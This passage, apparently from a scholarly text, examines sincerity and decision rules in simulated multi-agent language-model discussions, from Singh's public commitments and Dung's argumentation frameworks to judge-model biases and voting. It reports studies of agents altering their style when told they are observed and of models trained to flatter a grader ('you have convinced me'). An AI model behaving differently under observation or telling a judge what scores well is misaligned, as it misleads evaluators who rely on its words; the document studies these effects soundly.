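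Munindar Singh argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999) that an agent's beliefs remain undetermined even when one knows exactly how its makers built it. One program might store the sentence "it is raining" in a file called "beliefs" and never consult it, while another stores no sentences but closes the windows whenever its sensor gets wet. Singh also objected on philosophical grounds that communication is public while beliefs are private. For example, a person who raises her hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever she had in mind.

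Singh built an alternative on Habermas's three validity claims. Whoever makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can hold her to it. Writing C(*x*, *y*, *p*) for "*x* is committed to *y* that *p* holds", Singh gave each message type three commitments, one for each validity claim. For *inform* and *promise*, the sender owes the first two to the receiver and the third to the whole group:

| Validity claim | When *x* informs *y* that *p* | When *x* promises *y* that *p* will happen |
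|---|---|---|
| Truth, owed to *y* | *p* is true | *p* will happen |
| Sincerity, owed to *y* | *x* believes *p* | *x* intends to bring *p* about |
| Justification, owed to the group | *x* has reason to know *p* | *x* can bring *p* about |

FIPA's rule requires *x* to believe *p*, while Singh's requires *x* to be publicly committed to believing *p*, a commitment that sending the message creates. An outsider can find this commitment in the record, much as the Agora's commitment stores list what each participant has claimed. Further commitments can specify what *x* must do after breaking one. The record does not show whether *x* believes *p*, and Singh accepted that a liar may go undetected unless she contradicts herself.

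The third row departs from Habermas. The neighbour in Habermas's example claims a right to make her demand, whereas in Singh's account the sender of an *inform* message only needs grounds for what she says. The two accounts are closer on *permit*, where the sender commits herself to having the authority to release the receiver from an obligation.

Wooldridge kept a condition on the sender's inner state but defined that state so that one can check it against the code. Under this definition, an agent knows φ if φ holds in every situation in which its program could be at the same step with the same contents in memory. For example, a heating controller might send "the room is cold" only when its stored reading is below 15 degrees. If the system guarantees that the reading is always accurate, the controller knows that the room is cold, and an engineer can try to prove this from the program. But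 an agent can know only what is true, so a controller that passes on a faulty reading breaks the rule even when its message matches the reading. This makes the rule a standard of reliability more than of sincerity. It would also be of little use with a language model, since nobody could prove that a model says there is snow only when there is.

The argument for public meanings outlasted the older languages. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) still gives Singh's reason for them, that nobody has access to an agent's internal states. In his course slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018), Singh notes that the older languages were never widely adopted and calls compliance impossible when the rules refer to mental states.

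### What "be authentic" could demand

A designer can ask a language model for sincerity in one word, such as "authentic," but the word is ambiguous. If an agent plays the widow of eighty, the instruction might require it to say what the woman in the description would say. It might require the text to match what the same model tends to say and do in other situations. Or it might require the agent to be faithful to an actual widow who lives on the road.

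A researcher can use the transcript to test whether an agent stayed faithful to its persona. Flechtner had a second model recover a viewpoint from its written description before any discussion began. Running the same check on the agent's contributions, with the description hidden, would show whether the agent kept its viewpoint during the debate. If it did not, the agent may have drifted back to the model's usual opinions, or another agent may have persuaded it. A control in which the agent writes alone, like Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues, helps distinguish these explanations.

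Testing whether a statement matches the model's dispositions comes closest to what Habermas had in mind, because it compares words with conduct. The researcher can check an agent's public statement against its private answer, or ask the model what it would choose and then give it the choice. Asking the model whether it means what it says is less informative. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews experiments on such self-reports. Models trained into a particular habit could describe it when asked. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's computation and checked whether the model's account of its own state reflected it. The models showed some ability to do this, but it was highly unreliable and varied with the context.

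These two demands conflict when a persona disagrees with the model. An agent that plays the recluse well will defend positions that the model rejects when it has no assigned role. Nobody calls an actor a liar for this, because the audience knows it is watching a play. But a prompt that assigns a role and then asks for authenticity doesn't specify whether the agent should express the persona's views or the model's. The agents in Flechtner's main study had no personas, so "authenticity" could only have referred to the model's own dispositions.

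Evidence that a simulation is faithful to real people comes from outside it. A researcher can hold back some of the widow's survey answers and see whether the agent predicts them, or show her the transcript and ask what it gets wrong about her. Jang and colleagues' comparison with the South Korean reactor poll applied this kind of test to a whole group, and most of the models did badly. An agent that follows its description flawlessly can still fail such a test if the description is wrong. A person's approval of the transcript isn't conclusive, since the tenant who always defers to the recluse might well approve one in which she defers to him.

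FIPA's standard distinguishes two ways an agent can speak for someone else. Suppose the widow asks an agent to tell the nurse that the rota is unfair. Under strong proxying, the agent must itself believe that the rota is unfair before it may inform the nurse. Under weak proxying, it need not believe this, and tells the nurse only that the widow intends to inform her of it. Neither describes a simulated widow, because the real widow has sent no message. The simulation's contributions are better read as predictions, such as "a woman in this position would probably call the rota unfair". Somebody can check such a prediction by asking the real widow, without needing to ask whether the agent means it.

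### Speaking under observation

A change in a speaker's position with the audience is a reason to doubt its sincerity. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious. Each debate had ten rounds and four agents running on GPT-5.2. A notice in the prompt described the audience in one of five ways, with 20 debates for each. The main measure was how much the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, changed between the first round and the last.

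| What the notice told the agents | Rise in type-token ratio (standard deviation) | Average message, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating you | 24.9% (5.4) | 1,205 |
| You are being observed and evaluated (no observer named) | 24.2% (7.9) | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is auditing you, and no humans are | 22.2% (9.3) | 1,201 |
| You are isolated and nobody is observing you | 20.6% (7.7) | 1,198 |
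| Researchers are the audience but are not observing or evaluating you | 17.7% (8.0) | 1,239 |

The notice had a significant overall effect (*p* = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between agents under evaluation by university researchers and those with a passive audience (*p* = 0.034). The difference between observed and unobserved agents, the comparison most relevant to the paper's title, was 4.3 percentage points and not significant. Message length differed more clearly, though agents with a passive audience wrote only about 3% more than those in every other condition (*p* < 0.001).

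Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this pattern "functional strategic action" because the agents adjusted their form of speech to the expected audience. The label claims too much. A resident who speaks more formally to the town council than to her neighbours may mean every word in both places. Her sincerity would be in doubt if she told the council that the rota is fair and her neighbours that it is not. If anything, the study is reassuring on this point. In a close reading of the 3,971 messages, the researchers found the same philosophical positions at similar depth in every condition, although observed agents arranged them in numbered lists with bold headings and unobserved agents wrote flowing prose.

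The result is also limited because the study used one model and one topic, and a debate about machine consciousness may make a model unusually responsive to being told that researchers are evaluating it. The type-token ratio tends to be higher in shorter texts, so a change in message length from the first round to the last would affect it. The paper describes the condition with the AI auditor in two incompatible ways, as monitoring by a machine and as a rewording of an unobserved setting, which undermines its conclusion that human observers affect models more than automated ones do. The close agreement between two separate runs is more puzzling than reassuring. Their means match to a tenth of a percentage point in three of the four conditions compared, but with this much variation between debates, independent runs would normally differ by a point or two.

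Højmark and colleagues reported in July 2026 that training can teach models to side with their grader. In a simulated discussion with a judge model, an agent with this tendency might write "you have convinced me" because such sentences score well.

### Monti's case against machine speakers

Paolo Monti, a philosopher at the University of Milan-Bicocca, argues that good results on all these tests would not make a language model a sincere speaker. In his view, each validity claim depends on the speaker's relation to something beyond language. Claims to truth depend on access to the natural world, claims to rightness on social relations with other people, and claims to sincerity on an inner life. A model has learned from texts whose authors had all three relations, but it has none of its own. Monti concludes that it gives communicative performances without full communicative competence.

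Monti's second argument concerns freedom. Habermas's speakers can step back from the norms they follow and revise them in light of reasons. If a developer bans certain words, Monti writes, the chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it. He calls such systems linguistic machines, which produce speech without being communicative agents. Better explanations of a chatbot's answers, such as showing which training texts most influenced them, would narrow the gap but would not give the chatbot a world to refer to or an inner life to report.

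Parts of this argument are already out of date. In an earlier paper, *AI Enters Public Discourse*, Monti (2024) wrote that language models have no "actions" beyond their writing to back up a claim to sincerity. Many models now run programs, edit files and send messages, so anyone can check whether a model that promises to leave a file alone does so. By 2026 Monti was relying instead on the claim that models have no subjective states, for which he gives little argument. If he is right, consistent conduct shows only that a model is dependable. The example of the banned words is also weaker than it looks, because a model, like many employees, can object to a rule when asked even though it cannot change it.

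An employee, however, can resign, complain to a court or be dismissed, and Fenoglio bases a stronger version of the argument on this kind of difference. On Fenoglio's account, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge you, penalize you and stop taking your word. Such a position isn't an ability, so no test of a model's abilities can detect it, and a model doesn't acquire it by becoming more capable. The argument doesn't depend on any assumption about inner states. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

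If Fenoglio is right, Singh's public commitments do not carry over unchanged to simulated discourse. The owner of a trading program can be made to pay when it breaks a commitment, but when the simulated recluse breaks one, the program has usually finished running and nobody is liable. Somebody outside the simulation therefore has to take on the commitment. In 2024 Monti proposed that people who bring a model's text into a public debate should disclose where it came from and be ready to answer for its claims, especially those about truth and sincerity. He spreads the responsibility across owners, developers, users and those who share the text, which risks letting each of them blame the others. For a simulated discussion, the organizer who wrote the personas and published the result is the obvious person to answer for it.

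### Arguments without arguers

A defender of simulated discourse can accept everything Monti says and reply that a simulation needs only arguments. The objection that the weekly rota would give the widow work she cannot do is a good one whether a sincere neighbour, a devil's advocate or a program raises it. Hearers need a speaker to be sincere when they have to take her word for something, but her motives matter much less when they can examine the reasoning and the facts themselves. The Agora already let a participant represent a position instead of a person, and Monti himself accepts that a model's text can introduce neglected ideas into a debate. Insincere arguers even have an advantage where all the agents run on one model and tend to agree, since an agent told to oppose the majority may find an objection that none would have raised unprompted.

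This reply works for any contribution that a reader can check, but it does not cover omissions. A strategic speaker can mislead using only sound arguments if she leaves out the ones that hurt her case. Her opponents in a meeting supply the missing arguments, but when one model writes for both sides of a simulation, the opponent may overlook them too.

The reply also does not cover statements that only the person concerned can vouch for. The right to express desires and needs depends on such statements, and so does (U). Any resident can check whether a hired plough costs more than grit, but only the widow can vouch for "I would be ashamed to have the neighbours do my share." That sentence is still worth reading in a transcript, because it may never have occurred to the recluse that someone could feel this way. An organizer can mark such sentences and take them to the widow, who may say that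 she would be delighted to have the neighbours do her share.

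## Who or what decides which argument is better?

People in a discussion judge for themselves which argument is better, but a program that has to end with a result needs a decision rule. Designers have used five kinds. An argument can win if it survives all attacks, if it survives once somebody has ranked the values behind the arguments, if it changes people's minds, if a judge model selects it, or if most agents vote for it. All five also depend on things other than the quality of the argument.

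A case from legal philosophy shows how the first two work. An accident that was not his fault has left Hal, who is diabetic, without insulin. He will soon fall into a coma, so he hurries to the home of Carla, who has diabetes too. She is out, so he goes in and takes a dose from her supply. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

### Surviving every attack

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung tried to make precise the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He gave the example of two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations, because it does not recognize his own. The second answers that the lack of recognition is mutual, so neither is ahead. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist one,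 which would justify refusing to recognize it. If nobody answers this argument, the first person wins.

Dung's method disregards the content of the arguments and records only which argument attacks which. It rests on five definitions:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if the set contains an attack on each of the argument's attackers.
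- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if each of its arguments is acceptable with respect to it.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is as large as possible, so that adding anything would make it inadmissible.
- The *grounded extension* starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those they defend, and continues until there is nothing left to add.

A preferred extension is a position that someone can defend against every objection raised so far. The grounded extension contains only what a very cautious person would accept. Either would have restored the claim that chemical X causes cancer, but under the Risk Agora's status labels the claim stayed at Plausible.

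Suppose Hal's case consists of two arguments that attack each other. One is that he may take the insulin because his life depends on it, and the other is that he may not because it is Carla's property. Each defends itself by attacking its attacker, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each argument. The grounded extension is empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from. Dung's own example of such a tie is President Nixon, who as a Republican was presumably not a pacifist, but as a Quaker presumably was. The method shows that both positions are tenable and gives no reason to choose between them.

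This rule measures whether anyone has answered an argument. Every attack counts the same, even a frivolous one that nobody has answered yet. This matters more when language models write the arguments, because a model can keep producing objections long after a person would stop. Someone also has to decide beforehand which sentences count as arguments and which arguments attack each other.

### Ranking the values

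The two sides in a moral dispute often accept each other's arguments as sound. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, gave the example of taxes. One person wants to raise them for the sake of equality, and another wants to lower them for the sake of enterprise. Both may think that equality and enterprise are good and agree about how taxes would affect each, but they disagree about which matters more.

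Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), therefore attached a value to every argument and let each audience rank the values. He also distinguished between attacking an argument and defeating it. For a given audience, argument *x* defeats argument *y* if

*x* attacks *y*, and the audience does not prefer the value of *y* to the value of *x*.

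*Value-based Argumentation*, a later overview by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, keeps this condition. An attack always succeeds if both arguments rest on the same value. To find which arguments stand, a program deletes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's method to the rest.

This breaks the tie in Hal's case, and the result depends only on the audience's ranking. For an audience that ranks life above property, the life argument's attack succeeds and the property argument's attack fails, so Hal may take the insulin. For an audience with the opposite ranking, he may not, even though the arguments and attacks are the same.

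A ranking can break longer circles of attack in the same way. If the arguments in a circle rest on at least two values, at some point an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the circle. Bench-Capon proved that a complete ranking leaves exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty, unless all the arguments in some circle rest on a single value.

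His own version of the case has four arguments, which he took from the legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie:

- **A (life).** Hal is justified, because a person may use the property of others to save his life.
- **B (property).** It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- **C (property).** If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- **D (life).** If Hal were too poor to compensate her, he should still be allowed to take the insulin, because nobody should die of poverty.

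D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Christie added D, reasoning that if Hal would owe nothing when poor, he also owes nothing when he can afford to pay.

If values are ignored, the evaluation starts with D, which nothing attacks. D defeats C, the only argument attacking B, so B stands and defeats A. The conclusion is that Hal was not justified. This result is strange because D was supposed to help him. Without D, C would have defeated B, and A would have stood.

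If an audience ranks life above property, B's attack on A fails, so A stands whether or not B does. D still defeats C, so B stands too. This audience accepts that taking other people's property is wrong, but holds that Hal was justified and owes Carla nothing.

If property ranks above life, D's attack on C fails. C then defeats B, which leaves A without an attacker. Hal was justified, but he has to compensate Carla.

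| Argument | No values | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may save his life | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| B: Infringing property rights is wrong | Stands | Stands | Falls |
| C: Compensation respects Carla's rights | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| D: Nobody should die of poverty | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Bench-Capon called arguments like A and D, which stand under every ranking, *objectively acceptable*. B and C are *subjectively acceptable*, because they stand under at least one ranking. This distinction spares the designer of a simulated discourse from having to choose a ranking. A program can try them all and report that both audiences think Hal was justified and disagree only about compensation. This is practical as long as the list of values is short, since two values have two possible rankings and five have 120.

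"Objectively" is too strong, however, since the result depends on which arguments somebody has entered. Bench-Capon showed this by adding an argument F, also based on life, that Hal is endangering Carla, who may need the insulin herself. F attacks A, and C attacks F, because proper compensation would remove the danger. For an audience that puts life first, D defeats C, so F defeats A. For an audience that puts property first, C survives and defeats F, so A survives too. With F added, only people who rank property above life accept A, the argument that Hal may save his life.

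Bench-Capon resolved this by introducing a fact and letting facts outrank all values. If Carla has plenty of insulin, F fails for everyone, and A stands under both rankings again. But if someone claims that Carla doesn't have plenty of insulin, the two factual claims attack each other, and no ranking of values can decide between them. Anyone who wants to persuade others about Hal then has to settle the fact first.

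*Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, an earlier paper by Bench-Capon, reaches a different verdict on the same case. It uses six arguments, including one that nobody should save his own life by endangering another's. The argument that Hal may use Carla's property to save his life is defeated under both rankings, and he may take the insulin only if he can replace it before she needs it. If Carla is a pharmacist instead of a diabetic, taking the insulin does not endanger her, and the outcome depends on the ranking. The paper also explains where to insert a new argument to change the status of an existing one. For instance, attacking the right argument further back in the chain can turn an argument that no audience accepts into one that every audience accepts.

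The choice of value for each argument also affects the result. D could rest on equality instead of life, since it objects to letting the poor die where the rich would live. An audience that ranks life first, property second and equality third would then reject D's attack on C, and Hal would have to pay. If D rested on life, the same audience would not make him pay. The result under this decision rule therefore depends on the audience's priorities and the modeller's choices as well as the arguments.

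### Changing somebody's mind

Formal methods like Dung's can be poor at predicting which arguments people accept, according to studies cited in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021). Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg were building a program to persuade people, so they kept Dung's diagrams of which arguments attack each other but dropped his test of which arguments win. The program instead estimates what its listener believes and cares about.

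One of their examples is a student who is reluctant to give up smoking. She may fear that she will eat less and lose too much weight, or eat more and gain too much. A good answer to one fear does not address the other. In another, a hospital fundraiser stops a passer-by near a university. She guesses that he is a professor, so she mentions the hospital's cancer research and leaves out its hearing equipment for deaf people. When Hadoux and colleagues tested their program on human participants, it was more persuasive than a version that ignored beliefs and concerns.

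Using persuasion as a decision rule has some appeal for discourse ethics, because Habermas wanted the participants themselves to accept the result, and a change of mind is the most visible sign that they have. But persuasion also depends on how well an argument suits its listener, so the professor's donation does not show that research matters more than hearing. The fundraiser chose her words for their effect on him, which is strategic action, even if she also gave him a good reason.

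In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) used Habermas's theory of communicative action to study what makes model-written arguments persuasive. They took their data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The posts and comments all date from before 2016, so people wrote them. They had three models, including GPT-3.5, write counterarguments to the same posts, and used automatic classifiers to detect nine social purposes in the texts, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or pointing out similarities with the reader.

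Human comments with a delta had 84% higher odds of sharing knowledge than those without one, and 58% higher odds of pointing out similarities. The models' odds of doing these things were 47% and 39% lower than those of the successful human comments. However, nearly all the models' texts expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the paper's title, and their odds of offering support were more than six times as high.

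Dönmez and Falenska showed raters 100 posts, each with a human comment that had earned a delta and a counterargument by GPT-3.5. Three raters per post judged which of the two was more likely to change the poster's mind. The majority chose the model's text for 83% of the posts.

Dönmez and Falenska leave open why the raters preferred the model's texts. Expressions of trust cannot fully explain the preference, because it was about equally strong whether the human comment relied on trust or on knowledge. Agreement may partly explain it, since the raters agreed with 92 of the model's texts and only 66 of the human ones. But they still tended to prefer the model's text in the 58 cases where they agreed with both texts or with neither. The experiment did not control for length or topic.

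The raters also probably weren't measuring persuasion. Every human comment in the test had already changed the poster's mind, while no poster had seen the model's texts. The raters had to guess how a stranger would react, and their guesses went against the only direct evidence. A designer who asks simulated or human onlookers which argument is more persuasive will therefore learn which one the onlookers *expect* to persuade people. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 83% may not hold for current models.

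### Asking a judge model

A judge model can compare arguments in ordinary language without anyone drawing up a list of attacks or values. Researchers usually evaluate it by its agreement with people. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model on 15,000 pairs of arguments whose quality people had rated. They showed the models each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times.

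| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a consistent verdict | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Agreement with people on the other pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Agreement where people's ratings were close | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreement where people had a strong preference | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The models agreed with human judgments about 80% of the time overall, but did little better than chance on close pairs, where a discussion most needs a decision rule. Part of the problem is using human preference as the standard, because when people barely prefer one argument, there may be no right answer.

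*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) shows how weak the human standard can be. In its test, 288 people compared arguments about banning single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority in 72% of comparisons, while two people agreed with each other in only 56%. This does not show that the model judges better than a person, because a majority evens out individual differences and is easier to match than any one person. A fairer test leaves out one participant and compares how closely that participant and the model agree with everyone else. The model did at least as well as the participant 84% of the time. But if two people agree barely more often than chance, the majority's choice is weak evidence of which argument is better.

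Several judge models can agree with one another and still differ from people, so using more of them does not solve the problem. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the scores that five judge models and three people gave to the same answers to questions about culture. When the criterion was how well the answer did its task, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation among the people. For two criteria that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high. Judging which moral argument is better is probably closer to the subjective criteria.

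De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested what happens when a model is trained to write arguments that a judge model prefers. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that in each one a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The smaller Gemma model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers trained it to write more like the winners. They hoped that if it argued better, it would also judge better.

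| After training on argument quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever side that was | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve. It also used "must" and "should" more often, and words such as "because" and "though" less often. The judge had evidently rewarded firm-sounding verdicts. The researchers trained only one small model, once in each configuration, and compared its judging with people's only on general arguments, not on the moral ones it wrote. Even so, a designer should not assume that the argument a judge model prefers comes with the better moral judgement.

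### What else sways a judge model

Length is one influence on which argument is judged better. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model compared its own arguments, it favoured the longer ones, and the researchers had to subtract a penalty to cancel this out. The arguments still grew from an average of 780 words to 1,078 during training, because the penalty depended only on differences in length within a group and could not stop all the arguments from getting longer.

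*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found a different problem with length. It compared models' rankings of arguments in online debates with those of a formal method, which scores each argument by the other arguments that support or attack it. With plain instructions, the models matched the formal method best on short arguments and poorly on long ones. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step largely removed this difference.

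*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases in model judges and found that style bias was by far the largest, at 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the model, compared with at most 0.04 for the order of the answers. Most models favoured text with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose. A judge with this bias would tend to give higher scores to Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's observed agents, which differed from the unobserved ones mainly in their formatting.

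Judges may also favour their own writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies exaggerated this, because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the rank each medical answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from related models by about as much.

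Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the judges' bias, which was even slightly smaller when the names were visible. Among Choi and colleagues' debaters, by contrast, removing the labels had almost eliminated the bias towards one agent's answer. Those debaters were copies of one model and wrote alike, so only the labels distinguished them. A judge that compares different models can respond to the writing itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger for texts that a judge recognized as its own, and that it grew with the length of the text in a medical test and a coding test. Detailed scoring criteria did not remove the bias.

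A model's bias toward its own writing gives no persona an obvious advantage when the same model plays all the personas and judges them. The bias becomes a serious problem when the group mixes different models, or when the judge compares a simulated neighbour's argument with one that a real neighbour wrote. A designer can reduce it by using a judge from an unrelated family of models. The designer can also have a model rewrite all the arguments in a uniform style and length before the judge sees them, though the rewriting model might change what they say.

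### Counting votes

Voting leaves the decision to the agents that took part. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules in groups of three agents running on Llama 3, a model from 2024. Under the three consensus rules, the discussion continued until more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed on one solution. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed several solutions and then cast one vote each, ranked the solutions, distributed 25 points among them, or approved as many as they liked.

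Voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on tests of reasoning, while consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on tests of knowledge. Voting's lead on reasoning varied widely, from 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension to only 0.2 on questions that require several steps of reasoning. On the murder mysteries, the consensus groups scored no better than a single model, so discussion seems not to have helped them.

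Kaesberg and colleagues aimed to change only the decision rule, but the rules also changed how long the agents talked. Agents had to talk for three rounds before voting, whereas consensus groups stopped once enough agents agreed, after 1.4 rounds on average. Discussion length may therefore explain part of the difference in results between voting and consensus. In an earlier thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) also tested a rule under which one agent acts as judge. Like voting, this rule worked better on logic tasks than on knowledge tasks.

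Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, found a different pattern in law. Their groups of three had to decide whether an article of the Japanese Civil Code supported a given statement, for example that a guardian may cancel a ward's purchase of daily necessities. (The code says the guardian may not.) The table shows the average accuracy on three years of test questions:

| Model | One model alone | Consensus | Vote |
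|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus worked better with the two larger models, and voting worked better with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that small models give in too early when they have to agree, while larger ones correct one another's mistakes. This is plausible, but the differences are only two to four points, and each year's test had 109 questions or fewer. For two of the four models, asking a single copy of the model directly worked better than either rule.

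In both studies, accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion. A theorem in *Debate or Vote* (2025) helps to explain why talking adds so little. It describes agents that treat each answer they hear as one more piece of evidence. Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is 60%, as if it had seen six pieces of evidence for that answer and four against. It then hears from another agent that is equally likely to be right. With a probability of 60%, the other agent gives the right answer, and the belief rises to 7/11. With a probability of 40%, it gives a wrong answer, and the belief falls to 6/11. The expected belief is

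0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A vote, on the other hand, does help. If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The gain disappears if the agents always make the same mistakes, and Batra and colleagues found that debate can make copies of a model err together almost that completely.

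The theorem depends on a condition that a good discussion would violate. In the example, both agents hold the same belief, and the listener considers only the other agent's answer, not its reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites this result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial majority under other assumptions. The martingale result applies when agents influence one another without regard to who has the better reason, so it does not show that arguments are useless.

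These experiments all used questions with known answers. A vote on whether Hal owes Carla compensation cannot be checked against a known answer, and its result would depend on how many of the personas put life first. A vote measures how many agents support a position, and in a simulation the organizer decides how many there are.

Requiring unanimity avoids this, because the number of agents on each side no longer matters. It is also closer to Habermas's principle that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it. A majority could impose the weekly snow rota on the widow, but under unanimity her agent could block it. However, the recluse's agent could also block any alternative, even without a good reason. And the widow's veto helps her only if her agent uses it. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many solutions as they liked, 59% of the discussions ended without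 a decision, often because the agents had approved everything.

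## Does defining the better argument already settle the moral question?

A designer who asks a judge model for the better argument has to tell it what "better" means or leave the word undefined. When the agents are discussing a moral norm, either choice may favour one side before anyone has spoken. The worry amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. A program that has to pick the better argument needs a standard for comparing arguments.
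2. If the designer leaves "better" undefined, the model applies whatever standard its training supplied.
3. If the designer defines "better", the definition ranks some moral considerations above others before anyone has argued.
4. A standard that ranks moral considerations in advance settles the moral question.

It follows that the discussion never settles the question, whatever the designer does.

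The problem predates language models. People turn to fair procedures because they disagree about what is just, but Rosenfeld notes in a review of Habermas's work that procedural justice is difficult to achieve independently of substantive justice.

### Testing the premises

A program needs a standard for the better argument only if it has to pick a winner. Dung's method can return two defensible positions without choosing between them, and Alexy never expected his rules to give exactly one answer. But people usually run a simulation because they want an answer, so few designers can escape the dilemma by leaving the question open.

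There is good evidence that training supplies a standard. Given the same Reddit quarrels and the same instructions, GPT-4.1 took the poster's side far more often than Claude or Gemini did. This doesn't mean that each model contains a coherent moral theory, since judge models also respond to the order, length and formatting of the arguments. Without a definition of the better argument, a model may decide on grounds that aren't moral, which is no better for the people affected.

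Habermas and Alexy left "better" undefined too. Alexy argued that in practical questions, which depend on people's interests, there are "no good reasons as such". What counts as a good reason emerges only when the participants examine their reasons together. For example, the neighbours may not realize until the widow speaks that her shame at having others do her share is a reason they should consider. Alexy's theory assumes that people can generally tell good reasons from bad ones, much as a democratic constitution assumes but does not require that citizens are able to take part in politics.

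In a human discussion, the participants decide what makes an argument better. They can question one another about that standard, and they have to live with the norm they choose. A judge model replaces their judgement with its own and is not affected by the norm. Leaving "better" undefined therefore does less harm in Habermas's theory than in a program.

How far a definition ranks moral considerations depends on the definition. Four possible instructions to a judge model lead to different places on the snowy road:

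| What the judge should prefer | Where this leads |
|---|---|
| The argument that contradicts itself least and answers the most objections | To no particular policy, if both sides argue carefully |
| The argument for the greatest total benefit | To the weekly rota, if the commuters' gain outweighs the widow's burden |
| The argument whose conclusion every affected household could accept | Away from the rota, because of the widow |
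| The argument that treats all households identically | To the weekly rota, without exemptions |

The logical definition does not rank moral considerations, but we cannot use it to decide between two careful arguments. We can use the other definitions to decide because each contains a moral principle that some participants may reject. For example, a utilitarian, who judges norms by their total benefit, would not give the widow a veto.

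A vaguer instruction, such as the "common good" in Plurals and in Flechtner's prompt, only hides the choice. *Norms in Deliberation* (Corredor, 2018) recounts a criticism by the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who found two readings of Habermas's phrase about an interest common to all. On the weaker reading, the common interest is whatever comes out of a discussion that considers everyone's interests equally. On the stronger one, common interests already exist and the discussion has to find them. Habermas answered that such an interest is not given, which is closer to the weaker reading. Lafont replied that this makes a just norm indistinguishable from a legitimate one, meaning one that went through the right procedure.

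Neither reading gives a judge model a usable standard. If the common interest is the outcome of the discussion, the judge cannot use it to determine that outcome. If it exists beforehand, the judge must already have access to it, which leaves little need for a discussion.

A judge model would still rely on the standard from its training if a designer gave it no principles. Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, whom Corredor also discusses, hold that people can judge a case by working out what matters in it, without general principles. A designer could ask a judge model to do the same, but its training would then determine what it treats as relevant in the case.

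The claim that a ranking settles the question is the weakest of the premises. Suppose the judge must prefer whatever every household could accept. The rota loses as long as the widow cannot clear the road. If somebody shows that a light electric snow blower would let her do it easily, the rota may win under the same definition. The definition makes her ability to clear the road relevant, but argument is still needed to establish whether she can.

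A designer can measure how much the definition of the better argument influences the verdict. One test keeps the arguments fixed and changes the definition. If the verdict changes, it depended on the definition. Another test keeps the definition fixed and adds the best arguments anyone can find for the losing side. If none of them could change the verdict, the definition has settled the question alone. Most definitions will fall between having no influence and settling the question alone, so the dilemma is a matter of degree.

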